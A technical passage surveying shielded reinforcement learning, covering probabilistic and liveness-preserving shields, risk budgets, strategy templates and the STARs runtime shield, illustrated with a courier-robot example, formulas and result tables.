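A designer could also train without a shield and add one at deployment. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found that shielding during learning gave better results than adding a shield only at deployment. (The paper calls the first "pre-shielding" and the second "post-shielding", which differs from the usage above.) A policy trained without a shield was not trained with the shield's corrections, which can move the agent into situations the policy handles badly.

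Their work also illustrates why a penalty cannot replace a shield. A player has to keep a ball bouncing and is penalized 1 for each hit and 1,000 if the ball comes to rest. The strategy learned from these penalties needed about 48 hits in 120 seconds, which was close to optimal, but it was not safe. Their shields have a weaker guarantee than those of Alshiekh and colleagues because they are computed from a sampled approximation of the continuous motion, which makes the evidence for safety statistical.

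### When some risk is unavoidable

On the slippery floor, where "slow" also ends on the stairs once in a thousand attempts, a shield for "never X" must block "slow" too. The robot can still go to the charger or the storeroom, but it can no longer reach B from the crossing. The designer may prefer to accept a small risk and require only that the probability of ever reaching $\mathit{Bad}$ be at most a threshold $\nu$.

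An obvious approach is to check each action separately. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching $\mathit{Bad}$ from $s$ that any strategy can achieve. The risk of an action is then

$$\mathit{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s') \, V_{\min}(s'),$$

and the shield permits the action if its risk is at most the threshold. On the slippery floor, "slow" has a risk of 0.001, because after a lucky attempt the robot could go to the charger and stay there. A threshold of 1% therefore permits "slow" every time. But the robot does not stop after one attempt, and its risk grows to about 18% over 100 rounds.

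Lowering the threshold for each action does not solve the problem in general, because the right decision can depend on what happened earlier. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps and a limit of 0.2 on the total probability of failure. The first two steps each offer a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1, and the last step always fails with probability 0.1. Taking one risky action brings the total to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is within the limit, but taking two brings it to $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. The second risky action is therefore acceptable only if the agent did not take the first.

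Even a shield that remembers the history cannot permit every safe policy and block every unsafe one. Heck and colleagues prove this with a model in which the agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2. Each room has a safe action and an action that certainly leads to disaster, and the probability of disaster may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one room is therefore safe, while a policy that takes it in both fails with probability 1. The shield's decision can depend only on the room the agent has entered, so it must either permit the disastrous action in both rooms, which allows the unsafe policy, or block it in at least one, which interferes with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues show that the same conflict arises for every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

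They propose several shields that give up part of one requirement. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all the paths it did not take. If $s_0, \dots, s_t$ are the states visited so far, $p_k$ is the probability of the path up to $s_k$ under the agent's choices, and $a_k$ is the action chosen in $s_k$, the shield permits the next action as long as

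$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k \big( \mathit{risk}(s_k, a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k) \big) \le \nu - V_{\min}(s_0).$$

If the agent randomises, the risk is an average over its possible actions. This shield permits every safe policy, but also permits the disastrous action in both rooms, because taking it in either room alone adds exactly 0.5 to the risk. A pessimistic shield uses the worst case for the other paths. It is always safe, but blocks the disastrous action in both rooms.

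A saturated shield lies between the two. It is safe, but permitting any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, it might permit the disastrous action in the first room and block it in the second. Several saturated shields can exist for one MDP, so Heck and colleagues let the agent's behaviour determine which one they approach. They start from a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of situations and choices. For each entry, they compute the worst policy the shield would allow with that entry added, and keep the entry only if that policy stays within the limit.

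The shield can also be built while the agent is running, but it must be updated only between episodes. An update during an episode could permit the disastrous action in whichever room the agent had entered, because the shield would not yet have permitted that action in the other room.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent declare how much risk it reserves for each possible outcome. Their method, called ProbShield in later work, adds a budget $b$ to the state, which limits the probability of a violation from then on. The initial budget is $\nu$. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action $a$ and a new budget $b'(s')$ for each possible next state, such that

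$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s') \, b'(s') \le b, \qquad b'(s') \ge V_{\min}(s').$$

The expected budget can never rise, and a bad state always requires a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching a bad state is at most $\nu$.

Suppose the courier starts on the slippery floor with a budget of 1%. An attempt at "slow" uses 0.001 for the stairs. If the courier gives the same budget to each of the other two outcomes, each receives $(0.01 - 0.001)/0.999$, or about 0.00901. Repeating this calculation shows that the courier can attempt "slow" ten times before the remaining budget is too small for another attempt. After that, the courier can only go left or rest at the crossing.

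The budget also resolves the example with the two rooms. An agent that plans the disastrous action in the first room gives that room a budget of 1 and the other a budget of 0, and an agent with the opposite plan does the reverse. The shield can permit both safe policies because it receives these budgets before chance picks the room. The impossibility proof does not apply because it covers shields that use only the path and the choices along it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that a more general version of the shield, which also handles uncertain transition probabilities, admits all safe policies and no unsafe ones.

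Value iteration, the usual method for calculating $V_{\min}$, starts at 0 for all states that are not bad and approaches the true values from below. If the solver stops early, it underestimates the risk, and the shield may permit actions it should block. ProbShield therefore uses algorithms that also provide an upper bound.

### Falling back on a safe policy

Goodall and Belardinelli keep the agent's choices simpler. Their method, RECREG, has one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the probability of a violation. If the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy afterwards. It permits the action at step $t$ if this risk is below an allowance $\epsilon_t$, and otherwise the backup policy acts. The allowances must add up to at most the total limit $\epsilon$, and one possible choice is

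$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

They prove that the shielded policy then stays within the limit. This is easiest to see if the backup policy carries no risk, because each permitted action can then add at most $\epsilon_t$. For the courier on the slippery floor, the backup policy would be to go to the charger and stay there.

Fixed allowances can leave most of the budget unused. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, after the first five steps the allowance falls below the 0.001 that "slow" needs. If the robot spends the first two steps going to the charger and back, it gets at most three attempts at reaching B. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also describe a running budget. The shield deducts only the risk of an immediate violation from this budget, then adjusts it to account for the robot's survival. The same limit would then allow 51 attempts.

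RECREG covers regular safety properties, whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise. One example for Seaquest requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which takes an automaton with 31 states. Two versions of RECREG learn the risks from experience, while the exact version is given the transition probabilities. The following table compares the exact version with ProbShield on four small tasks, where a higher return is better.

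| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks, although ProbShield preserves the optimal policy in theory. ProbShield has to learn how to divide its budget among all possible next states, which is hard when there are many actions and outcomes. Each method fell short of the required safety on one task, but within the reported margin of error. Goodall and Belardinelli also helped develop ProbShield, so they had no obvious reason to handicap it.

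### Tools for Python

Most reinforcement learning research uses Python, but Tempest, the main tool for computing probabilistic shields, ran from the command line. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that connects Tempest to Gymnasium, the standard Python interface for learning environments. The user supplies a model in the language of the model checker PRISM, a safety property and a threshold. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training. It then wraps the environment in a shield that either hides unsafe actions from the learner or replaces them after the learner has chosen.

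The user also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. To replace an unsafe action, the user can choose a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action with the highest learned value. If no action meets the threshold, a shield that acts before the agent chooses permits only the actions with the lowest risk.

Writing the model is often the hardest part, so a companion library, MiniGridSafe, generates it automatically for grid worlds, which can include slippery tiles and hostile agents. In one grid world, the agent must avoid lava and slips to the side with probability 0.1. Agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava, while unshielded agents kept falling in throughout training. In another, a shield with threshold 0 kept the agent away from a patrolling opponent,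 which the unshielded agent never learned to avoid. These results are averages over five runs.

TempestPy applies its threshold to each action separately, so risks can add up unless the threshold is 0. For example, a threshold of 0.1 would let the courier take "fast" on every trip. The tool also stores every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods.

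### The objection that shields are overcautious

A shield for absolute safety blocks an action even if the chance of a later violation is tiny. Heck and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on four models: a slippery corridor, a device that manages its battery, and two versions of a drone delivery task. The agents in the table were trained for reward alone, and the limit on the probability of a violation was 20%. The step-by-step shield compares the risk of each action with a fixed allowance. They update the online shield between episodes.

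| Model | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield: actions allowed | Step-by-step shield: actions allowed (risk) | Online shield: actions allowed (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 2.0% | 73.5% (12.5%) | 93.6% (12.5%) |
| Battery | 47.9% | 77.1% | 100% (47.9%) | 87.0% (6.2%) |
| Drone, small | 24.0% | 20.7% | 100% (24.0%) | 53.8% (16.0%) |
| Drone, large | 91.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% (13.9%) | 73.3% (19.7%) |

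The corridor supports the objection most strongly, because the agent was already within the limit and the absolute shield still allowed only 2% of its actions. The online shield allowed more than the absolute one on all four models and stayed within the limit. The step-by-step shield did better on the large drone model, but it allowed every action on two others and exceeded the limit there.

The pessimistic shield was also too cautious in these tests, as was a common shield that permits an action only if its risk is within a certain factor of the lowest achievable risk. That lowest risk was 0 on all four models, so the common shield blocked every risky action whatever the factor.

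A more permissive shield needs data and computing time. On most models, the shields built from logs came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps. The online shield processed 700 to 1,800 queries per second, while the absolute shield processed 2,200 to 2,900. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. For an agent that acted at random on the small drone model, the online shield was no more permissive than the absolute one, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history.

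Shields can also block more actions than necessary because their model is too coarse. If the courier's map recorded only that walking towards B may end on the stairs, without distinguishing "slow" from "fast", the shield would block both. The designer should then refine the model rather than raise the threshold, which would permit "fast" too. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that a shield needs some such model, since it cannot identify dangerous actions without one. They consider the effort of building it justified where learning has to be safe.

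## Preserving the liveness part while maximising reward

Even with a shield that enforces "never X", the courier learns to stay at the charger forever. This policy has the highest possible value from the charger, 10, but it satisfies the whole specification with probability 0.

Blocking every action that can leave the almost-sure winning region does not change the learned policy. The block forbids "rest" as well as "fast", so the robot can no longer shut itself in the storeroom. But "stay" at the charger leads back to the winning state $(A,q_1)$, so a program that checks actions one at a time never blocks it.

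Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write their shield specifications in GR(1), a fragment of LTL in which the system must meet its guarantees as long as the environment meets certain assumptions. Both the assumptions and the guarantees may include conditions that must hold infinitely often, and a solver needs only polynomial time. The shield keeps the run in the winning region, and they prove that from every state the agent visits, some strategy can still achieve the recurring goals. They note that the shield does not force the agent to follow such a strategy.

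### Why no best strategy exists

For a safety property, one permissive strategy can contain all the safe ones. No winning permissive strategy can contain all the winning ones for the courier's whole specification. For every number $n$, the strategy "stay $n$ times on each visit to the charger, then deliver" wins with probability 1, so a permissive strategy that contained all of these would have to allow another stay after any number of stays. It would then also allow the robot to stay forever, so it would not be winning. This holds even with unlimited memory, because the argument applies to any rule that lists the permitted actions after each history.

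The reward has a similar gap. A policy is worth 10 from the charger only if it earns 1 on every step with probability 1, which means that it never leaves. Every winning strategy leaves at some point and is worth less. If the robot stays $n$ times before each delivery, its value on arriving at the charger is

$$V_n = \frac{10\,(1 - 0.9^n)}{1 - 0.9^n c}, \qquad c = 0.9^3 \cdot \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.596.$$

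The numerator is the reward from $n$ stays. The factor $c$ is the average discount over the trip to B and back: three certain steps contribute $0.9^3$, and the attempts at "slow" contribute $0.45/0.55$. As $n$ grows, $V_n$ approaches 10 but never reaches it. The robot needs 57 stays per visit to come within 0.01. (Strategies that leave at random moments can come just as close.)

The gap depends on discounting. If the robot maximised its average reward per step instead, it could stay once on its first visit, twice on its second and so on. Deliveries would take up a shrinking share of its time, so its average reward would tend to the maximum of 1, and it would still deliver infinitely often. This strategy needs unlimited memory to count the visits.

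### Computing a permissive strategy, then learning within it

Wen and colleagues illustrated the missing optimum with an even smaller system of two states, where the specification only requires reaching the second state eventually. Every action in the first state, including the one that leaves it, earns 10, while the action in the second state earns 0. Postponing the move by one step therefore always increases the discounted return. They conclude that an optimal winning strategy would need infinite memory, but no winning strategy is optimal here, even with infinite memory, because every run that reaches the second state could have waited one step longer.

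They therefore require only a permissive strategy, which must win and contain every memoryless winning strategy, rather than a maximally permissive one, which must contain all winning strategies. In the two-state system, the only memoryless winning strategy moves to the second state immediately. A strategy that permits only this move is permissive, and so is one that also permits staying in the first state once before moving. The solver's choice between such strategies limits how much reward the learner can find later.

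In the first stage of the method, the solver stores the permissive strategy's memory in the states of the game and removes all transitions that the strategy forbids. In the second stage, the learner maximises the reward in the remaining game, and the policy it learns also applies to the original game.

A policy's value is its worst-case discounted reward, because the environment is an adversary. The learner needs no information about the specification and uses maximin-Q, a variant of Q-learning that maximises over the system's actions and minimises over the environment's.

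Maximally permissive strategies exist for exactly the "reactive safety" properties, which amount to safety properties once the interaction with the environment is taken into account. Computing such a strategy can take doubly exponential time in general, but it takes time linear in the number of transitions and the length of the formula if the formula restricts only the initial state and each pair of consecutive states. The optimality proof by Wen and colleagues covers this class.

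Their first experiment belongs to this class. Two robots take turns moving on a square grid, and the system's robot must never collide with the other. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the two are diagonal to each other, with a discount factor of 0.9, but the solver is not given this reward function. On a 4 by 4 grid, the robot can always reach a diagonal position within three steps. If it needs at least $k$ steps, no strategy can earn more than $10 \cdot 0.9^k$. The learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which equal the upper bounds for $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$, so the learned strategy was optimal. On a 10 by 10 grid, the solver took 300 seconds, and the learner took 772 seconds and 15.6 million iterations.

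The second experiment added a liveness requirement. If the other robot visits two opposite corners infinitely often, the system's robot must visit the remaining two infinitely often. The system's robot may follow the best collision-free strategy for any finite number of moves before starting these visits, so the best achievable values should be almost the same as before. The learned values were at most about 5.5, because the permissive strategy had excluded too many winning strategies for the learner to do better.

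### Adding a counter

In their third experiment, Wen and colleagues recover most of this loss. The robot must avoid collisions and visit one of two given cells infinitely often. They add a counter for the robot's moves since its last visit to either cell and require it to stay below a limit. The limit turns the liveness requirement into a deadline, which is a safety property, so a maximally permissive strategy exists for each limit. A higher limit permits everything that a lower one does. On a grid of 3 by 3 cells, they obtained these results:

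| Counter limit | Highest learned value | Learning iterations | Learning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| no counter | 5.74 | 200,000 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 190,000 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 330,000 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 9.24 | 550,000 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 830,000 | 41.5 |
| 14 | 9.70 | 1,720,000 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 5,340,000 | 275.9 |

Even the lowest limit gave a much higher value than the memoryless permissive strategy, for the same amount of learning. Each further improvement took more learning. Raising the limit from 14 to 20 added 0.16 to the value and tripled the number of iterations. Because the grid is tiny, the table shows how the trade-off works but not how much learning a larger system would need.

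A deadline does not work for the courier because "slow" can fail any number of times in a row, so no strategy can guarantee a delivery within 20 steps or any other fixed number. In every round the robot would miss the deadline with some positive probability, and over infinitely many rounds it would miss it at least once with probability 1. A solver would find the safe region for the deadline empty.

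The designer can limit the robot's delays instead. In each winning state, the solver's strategy specifies one action that makes progress towards $(B,q_2)$. Any other permitted action counts as a delay. A counter tracks these delays and resets when the robot visits $(B,q_2)$. Once the counter reaches its limit, the robot can take only the solver's action. If the robot never visited $(B,q_2)$ again, it could delay only finitely many times. After its last delay it would follow the solver's strategy, which reaches $(B,q_2)$ with probability 1. Every policy that respects the limit therefore satisfies the specification with probability 1, even while the robot explores.

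The counter has to include all delays, not only stays. Otherwise a robot that had used up its stays could go back and forth between the charger and the crossing forever. But staying at the charger is the only delay that earns anything, so the best policy spends the whole allowance there:

| Limit on delays | Value from the charger | Average reward per step | Average steps per round | Product states |
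|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.32 | 0.50 | 10 | 24 |
| 10 | 8.22 | 0.67 | 15 | 44 |
| 20 | 9.47 | 0.80 | 25 | 84 |

The designer has to choose the limit before the reward is known. A higher limit gives the learner more freedom but also more states to explore, and in this building it makes deliveries rarer. Any fixed limit rules out some correct strategies.

### Strategy templates

Strategy templates avoid choosing a number. Instead of listing the permitted actions at each step, a template states conditions on how often the system uses certain actions over the whole run. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, developed them for deterministic games between a system and its environment. A template has three parts:

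- The system never takes an unsafe action.
- It takes a co-live action only finitely often.
- A live group is a set $H$ of state-action pairs. If the run visits the states of these pairs infinitely often, the system must take actions from $H$ infinitely often. Written as a formula, with $\mathit{src}(H)$ for the states, this is $GF\,\mathit{src}(H) \rightarrow GF\,H$.

For the courier, the unsafe actions are "rest" and "fast" at both crossing states, and there are no co-live actions. The solver's strategy gives four live groups of one pair each: "slow" in $(C,q_1)$, "go" in $(A,q_1)$, "left" in $(C,q_0)$ and "go" in $(B,q_0)$. For instance, if the robot is at the charger infinitely often, it must leave infinitely often.

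These conditions are enough to win. Suppose the robot follows them but visits $(B,q_2)$ only finitely often. It must then visit at least one of the other four states infinitely often. The conditions lead from $(B,q_0)$ to $(C,q_0)$, then to $(A,q_1)$ and then to $(C,q_1)$, so the robot visits $(C,q_1)$ infinitely often. There it tries "slow" infinitely often, and with probability 1 infinitely many of these attempts succeed, which contradicts the assumption.

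The courier's template excludes no successful run either, because every round must include "left", "go" and "slow" in the states above, and a robot at $(B,q_0)$ must eventually leave. It permits 20 stays per visit, a million, or a number that grows by one with each visit. This is consistent with the earlier argument because a template is not a list of permitted actions. However, a program cannot enforce the template by blocking actions, because no finite history violates a live group.

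Live groups can exclude some winning strategies. Anand and colleagues give an example with three vertices, where the system must visit $d$ infinitely often. From $a$ it can move to $b$ or directly to $d$, and at $b$ the opponent either continues to $d$ or returns to $a$. The system wins if it tries $b$ first and moves directly to $d$ only when the opponent sends it back. But if the opponent always continues to $d$, the system visits $a$ infinitely often and never makes the direct move that the template requires. An earlier kind of template by Klein, Baier and Klüppelholz captures all winning strategies, but Anand and colleagues describe it as more complicated and requiring more computation.

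Computing the templates takes no longer in the worst case than solving the game. The designer can add requirements later by combining their templates, unless the templates conflict. This happens, for example, when the only live action in a state is co-live in another template. The algorithm then forbids visiting such states infinitely often and recomputes the templates. In theory, it can then miss part of the winning region, but it found the full region in all 1,400 benchmark games.

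### Turning a template into behaviour

A program that follows a template still needs a rule for when to leave the charger. The simplest rule in the 2023 paper removes the unsafe and co-live actions and then cycles through the rest. The courier would alternate between "stay" and "go" at the charger, which satisfies the specification but ignores the reward.

*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends templates to games with chance. Actions are chosen at random, with probability proportional to their weights. Each weight starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\beta \ge 1$ whenever a live action is used, or by $\alpha < 1$ whenever a co-live action is used. A large $\beta$ makes the system reach its goals faster. With $\beta = 2$, the courier's weight for "go" doubles every time it leaves the charger,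 so it would stay there only twice on average in its entire run.

Phalakarn and colleagues argue that the system then uses each co-live action infinitely often with probability 0. With $\beta = 1$, this does not follow. The weight of a co-live action falls only when the system uses it, so its probability stays constant and positive between uses. If the run keeps returning to the state where the action is available, the system will use the action again with probability 1, and therefore infinitely often. For the claim to hold, the probability must fall fast enough that its sum over all visits is finite. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026), which extends templates to games where the players move simultaneously, similarly requires the accumulated probability of co-live actions to remain bounded.

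### STARs: correcting a finished policy

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses templates to correct an already trained policy. STARs stands for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". The method covers all ω-regular specifications, which are those that some Büchi automaton can recognise. These include every LTL formula.

The shield looks at the probabilities $\mu(a)$ that the trained policy assigns to the actions in the current state. It also keeps two kinds of counts. For each co-live action, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has taken it. For each live group, $n_H$ is the number of times the agent has been in one of the group's states since it last took an action from the group. With an enforcement parameter $\eta > 0$, the shield calculates

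$$\mu'(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe}, \\ \mu(a) - \eta\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live}, \\ \mu(a) + \eta\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H, \\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It replaces negative results with 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a small threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

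Suppose the courier's policy chooses "stay" with probability 0.99 and "go" with probability 0.01, and $\eta = 0.1$. After $k$ stays in a row, the shielded robot stays again with probability $0.99/(1 + 0.1k)$, which is 0.495 for $k = 10$. It stays about 4 times per visit on average, or about 12 times if $\eta = 0.01$, compared with 99 times without the shield. The threshold $\theta$ guarantees that the robot eventually leaves. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.001$, the shield rules out "stay" after 9,890 stays in a row, although the robot will almost certainly have left long before.

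The shield subtracts a fixed amount each time the agent uses a co-live action, so the probability of that action reaches 0 after finitely many uses. Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy follows the template and therefore satisfies the specification from every winning state. The policy satisfies it either surely or with probability 1, depending on how the designer computes the template. For the courier, only the guarantee with probability 1 is possible.

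They also prove that, if every state is winning, one can choose $\eta$ and $\theta$ so that the shield lowers the discounted reward by less than any given amount. This works because discounting makes only the early part of a run important, and a small $\eta$ hardly changes the probabilities of short histories. The designer can ensure that every state is winning by restricting training to the winning region, which for the courier means its five winning states. For average reward, the proof covers Büchi conditions and also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.

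These results do not determine how often the robot delivers. Anand and colleagues point out that in a winning region where every state can reach every other, a policy that keeps giving every action a positive probability satisfies the specification with probability 1, even without a shield. Suppose the robot prefers to return to the charger and stay there, but picks a random permitted action one time in ten. Starting from the charger, it takes 820 steps on average to complete a delivery, compared with 3 for the solver's strategy.

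A shield can also be inefficient, because the trained policy does not take it into account. Suppose the courier's policy chooses "left" with probability 0.99 whenever B is due. With $\eta = 0.1$, the shield gets the robot to leave the charger, but at the crossing the policy sends it back about 8 times per delivery. A round then takes about 61 steps and earns an average of 0.64 per step. A learner with a limit of 20 delays completes a round in 25 steps and earns 0.80 per step. With STARs, however, the designer does not have to retrain the policy.

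### The experiments with STARs

Anand and colleagues tested the method on 383 randomly generated grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide, with walls between some cells. They trained a robot to maximise its average reward and then required it to visit a region infinitely often. This region was far from the rewards in 189 grids and close to them in 194. They compared STARs with a simple alternative that randomly perturbs the policy, and ran each robot for 100,000 steps.

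At a similar average reward, the robot visited the region much more often with STARs than with random perturbation. Random perturbation made the robot wander around the whole grid and reach the region by accident, and stronger perturbation could not raise the frequency of visits beyond a very low level. With STARs, a higher enforcement parameter produced more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the region was far away. The comparison mainly shows that guided corrections are better than random ones, because it leaves out the two most closely related shields, whose implementations were not accessible.

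The operator can change the enforcement parameter while the robot is running, for example to send it to a charging station when its battery is low. For a discounted reward, Anand and colleagues suggest starting with a very low value and raising it later, when discounting has made the remaining reward small. The operator can also add a new goal during a run, as long as the robot can satisfy both the old and new goals from its current state.

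They also applied STARs to Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The original policy landed safely but not always on the pad, and the shield had to guide it there. Since the simulation is continuous, they specified the goal on a grid that approximates it. They report no success rates for this test, and they leave to future work the approximations that would preserve the guarantee when the exact model is unavailable.

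STARs require a graph of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities or the rewards. An error in this graph can be more harmful in a STAR than in a shield that only blocks actions. Suppose the robot works on the slippery floor, but the graph omits the transition from "slow" to the stairs. The template then requires the robot to try "slow" infinitely often, and the shield drives it onto the stairs with probability 1, even if the original policy would have stayed at the charger forever.

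## Starting reinforcement learning from a winning strategy

The solver's strategy for the courier never stays at the charger, so a learner that follows it exactly never receives a reward to learn from. A useful initial strategy has to win and also try other actions. Choosing at random among the actions that the solver left in the winning region does both.

### Why random choice inside the winning region wins

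Let $W$ be the winning region of a finite product MDP. The surviving actions are those whose possible outcomes all lie in $W$. Suppose a policy chooses only surviving actions and, regardless of history, gives each one in the current state a probability of at least $q > 0$. Then it visits $\mathit{Acc}$ infinitely often with probability 1 from every state in $W$. The simplest example is the uniform policy, which picks each surviving action with equal probability. For the courier, this policy has $q = 1/2$ because each of the five winning states has two surviving actions.

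The proof is the one for the solver's strategy with one change. The policy now picks an action that makes progress only with probability at least $q$, so the bound $p^n$ becomes $(qp)^n$, where $p$ is again the smallest positive transition probability and $n$ the number of states in $W$. The probability of missing $\mathit{Acc}$ for $kn$ steps in a row is therefore at most

$$\big(1 - (qp)^n\big)^k,$$

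which still tends to 0 as $k$ grows.

The proof uses the bound $q$ only for an action that makes progress, so the policy may give the other surviving actions any probability, including zero. The policy may also have memory and change after every step, for instance because a learner keeps updating it, as long as the bound still holds.

A policy that wins with probability 1 can still take a very long time to do so. For example, a robot may have to cross a corridor of 20 cells to reach a goal at the far end, where "forward" moves it one cell and "back" returns it to the entrance. The robot must choose "forward" 20 times in a row, which takes 2,097,150 steps on average under the uniform policy and about 72 under a policy that picks "forward" with probability 0.9.

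Learners usually explore less and less, and then no fixed $q$ exists. Whether the courier still wins depends on how it reduces its exploration. Suppose its best policy so far is to return to the charger and stay there, and it deviates from this policy with probability $1/k$ on its $k$-th visit to a state. The sum of $1/k$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the courier leaves the charger infinitely often. For the same reason, it tries "slow" at the crossing infinitely often, so it wins.

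Suppose the robot deviates with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ of the whole run. A delivery requires two deviations in a row, one to leave the charger and one to choose "slow", which happens with probability about $1/t^2$. The sum of $1/t^2$ is finite, so with probability 1 the robot makes only finitely many more trips to B.

### Opponents and other winning conditions

The theorem extends to turn-based stochastic games. In the winning region outside $\mathit{Acc}$, every move by the opponent brings the run closer to $\mathit{Acc}$. The controller brings it closer with probability at least $q$ in its own states, and random transitions do so with probability at least $p$. The bound above therefore holds against every opponent, including one who remembers the whole history. This is compatible with a remark by Phalakarn and colleagues about their templates, that for a Büchi condition a strategy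 could choose uniformly among the moves that stay in the winning region.

According to *Strategy Complexity of Büchi Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024), finite memory can be insufficient for Büchi conditions when players move simultaneously, even in finite games.

The theorem also depends on the Büchi condition. Suppose a robot can move freely between two places, a and b, and has to satisfy $FG\,a$. With a deterministic Rabin automaton, every product state is winning, because the robot can always return to a and stay there. The solver therefore keeps every action, and the uniform policy violates $FG\,a$ because it visits b infinitely often with probability 1. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this problem in an MDP. After the jump to "only a from now on", moving to b leads to the trap, so the solver deletes that move. The uniform policy on this product eventually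 jumps and then stays at a.

### What the courier earns

The table compares policies for the courier robot. A round starts when the robot arrives at the charger and ends when it first returns there after a delivery. In the rows with a leaving probability, the robot leaves the charger with that probability at each step, then follows the solver's strategy to complete the round directly.

| Policy | Value from the charger | Average steps per round | Average reward per step |
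|---|---|---|---|
| Solver's strategy | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Uniform | 2.41 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Leave with probability 0.1 | 6.90 | 14 | 0.64 |
| Leave with probability 0.01 | 9.61 | 104 | 0.95 |
| Leave with probability 0.001 | 9.96 | 1,004 | 0.995 |
| Stay forever | 10 | no rounds | 1 |

If the robot leaves with probability $x$, its value is

$$V = \frac{1 - x}{1 - 0.9\,(1 - x) - c\,x}, \qquad c \approx 0.596,$$

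where $c$ is again the average discount over the trip to B and back. As with a fixed number of stays per visit, the value approaches 10 but reaches it only if the robot breaks the specification.

Under the uniform policy, the robot wastes much of its time, often turning back at the crossing before it has delivered anything and sometimes waiting at the depot. A robot that leaves the charger with probability 0.1 delivers slightly more often and earns over three times as much per step.

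The uniform policy is a winning strategy, but a single greedy improvement of it breaks the specification. Under the uniform policy, the crossing is worth 1.84. At the charger, staying once and then continuing at random is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2.41 \approx 3.17$, while leaving is worth $0.9 \times 1.84 \approx 1.65$. A learner that switches to the better action in every state therefore stays at the charger forever.

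### What survives the learning updates

A learner can use the solver's result as a random policy to explore with, as initial Q-values, as demonstrations to imitate, or as a fallback. The following table assumes that a program permanently blocks all actions that leave the winning region. Without this block, even the safety part depends on what the learner does.

| Use of the result | While the learner updates | Once it acts greedily |
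|---|---|---|
| Random policy | wins with probability 1 if $q$ stays above a fixed bound | only safety is guaranteed |
| Initial Q-values | only safety is guaranteed | only safety is guaranteed |
| Demonstrations | wins if the copy keeps choosing progress with enough probability | only safety is guaranteed |
| Fallback | wins with probability 1 | still wins, if the fallback remains active |

The random policy works well with Q-learning, which can learn the best values from steps that another policy chose. The courier can follow the random policy throughout training, deliver about every 15 steps, and still learn that staying at the charger is worth 10. The problem arises only when it begins to act on these values. Taking a random surviving action one time in ten preserves the guarantee and is worth 9.06 from the charger, but each delivery then takes the 820 steps calculated earlier. Leaving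 the charger with probability 0.01 and completing the round directly is worth more and takes fewer steps per delivery.

Initial Q-values have the weakest effect. The solver cannot calculate the true values without the reward, but it can set $Q$ to 1 for its own action in each state and to 0 for every other surviving action. If the courier always picks the action with the highest estimate, the solver's actions keep positive estimates and the others stay at 0, so the courier delivers forever and never discovers the reward. If it also explores, the advantage of the solver's actions soon disappears. With a learning rate of 0.5, two exploratory stays at the beginning raise $Q(A, \textit{stay})$ to 0.95 and then to 1.425, which exceeds the estimate of 1 for "go", so a greedy courier stays from then on.

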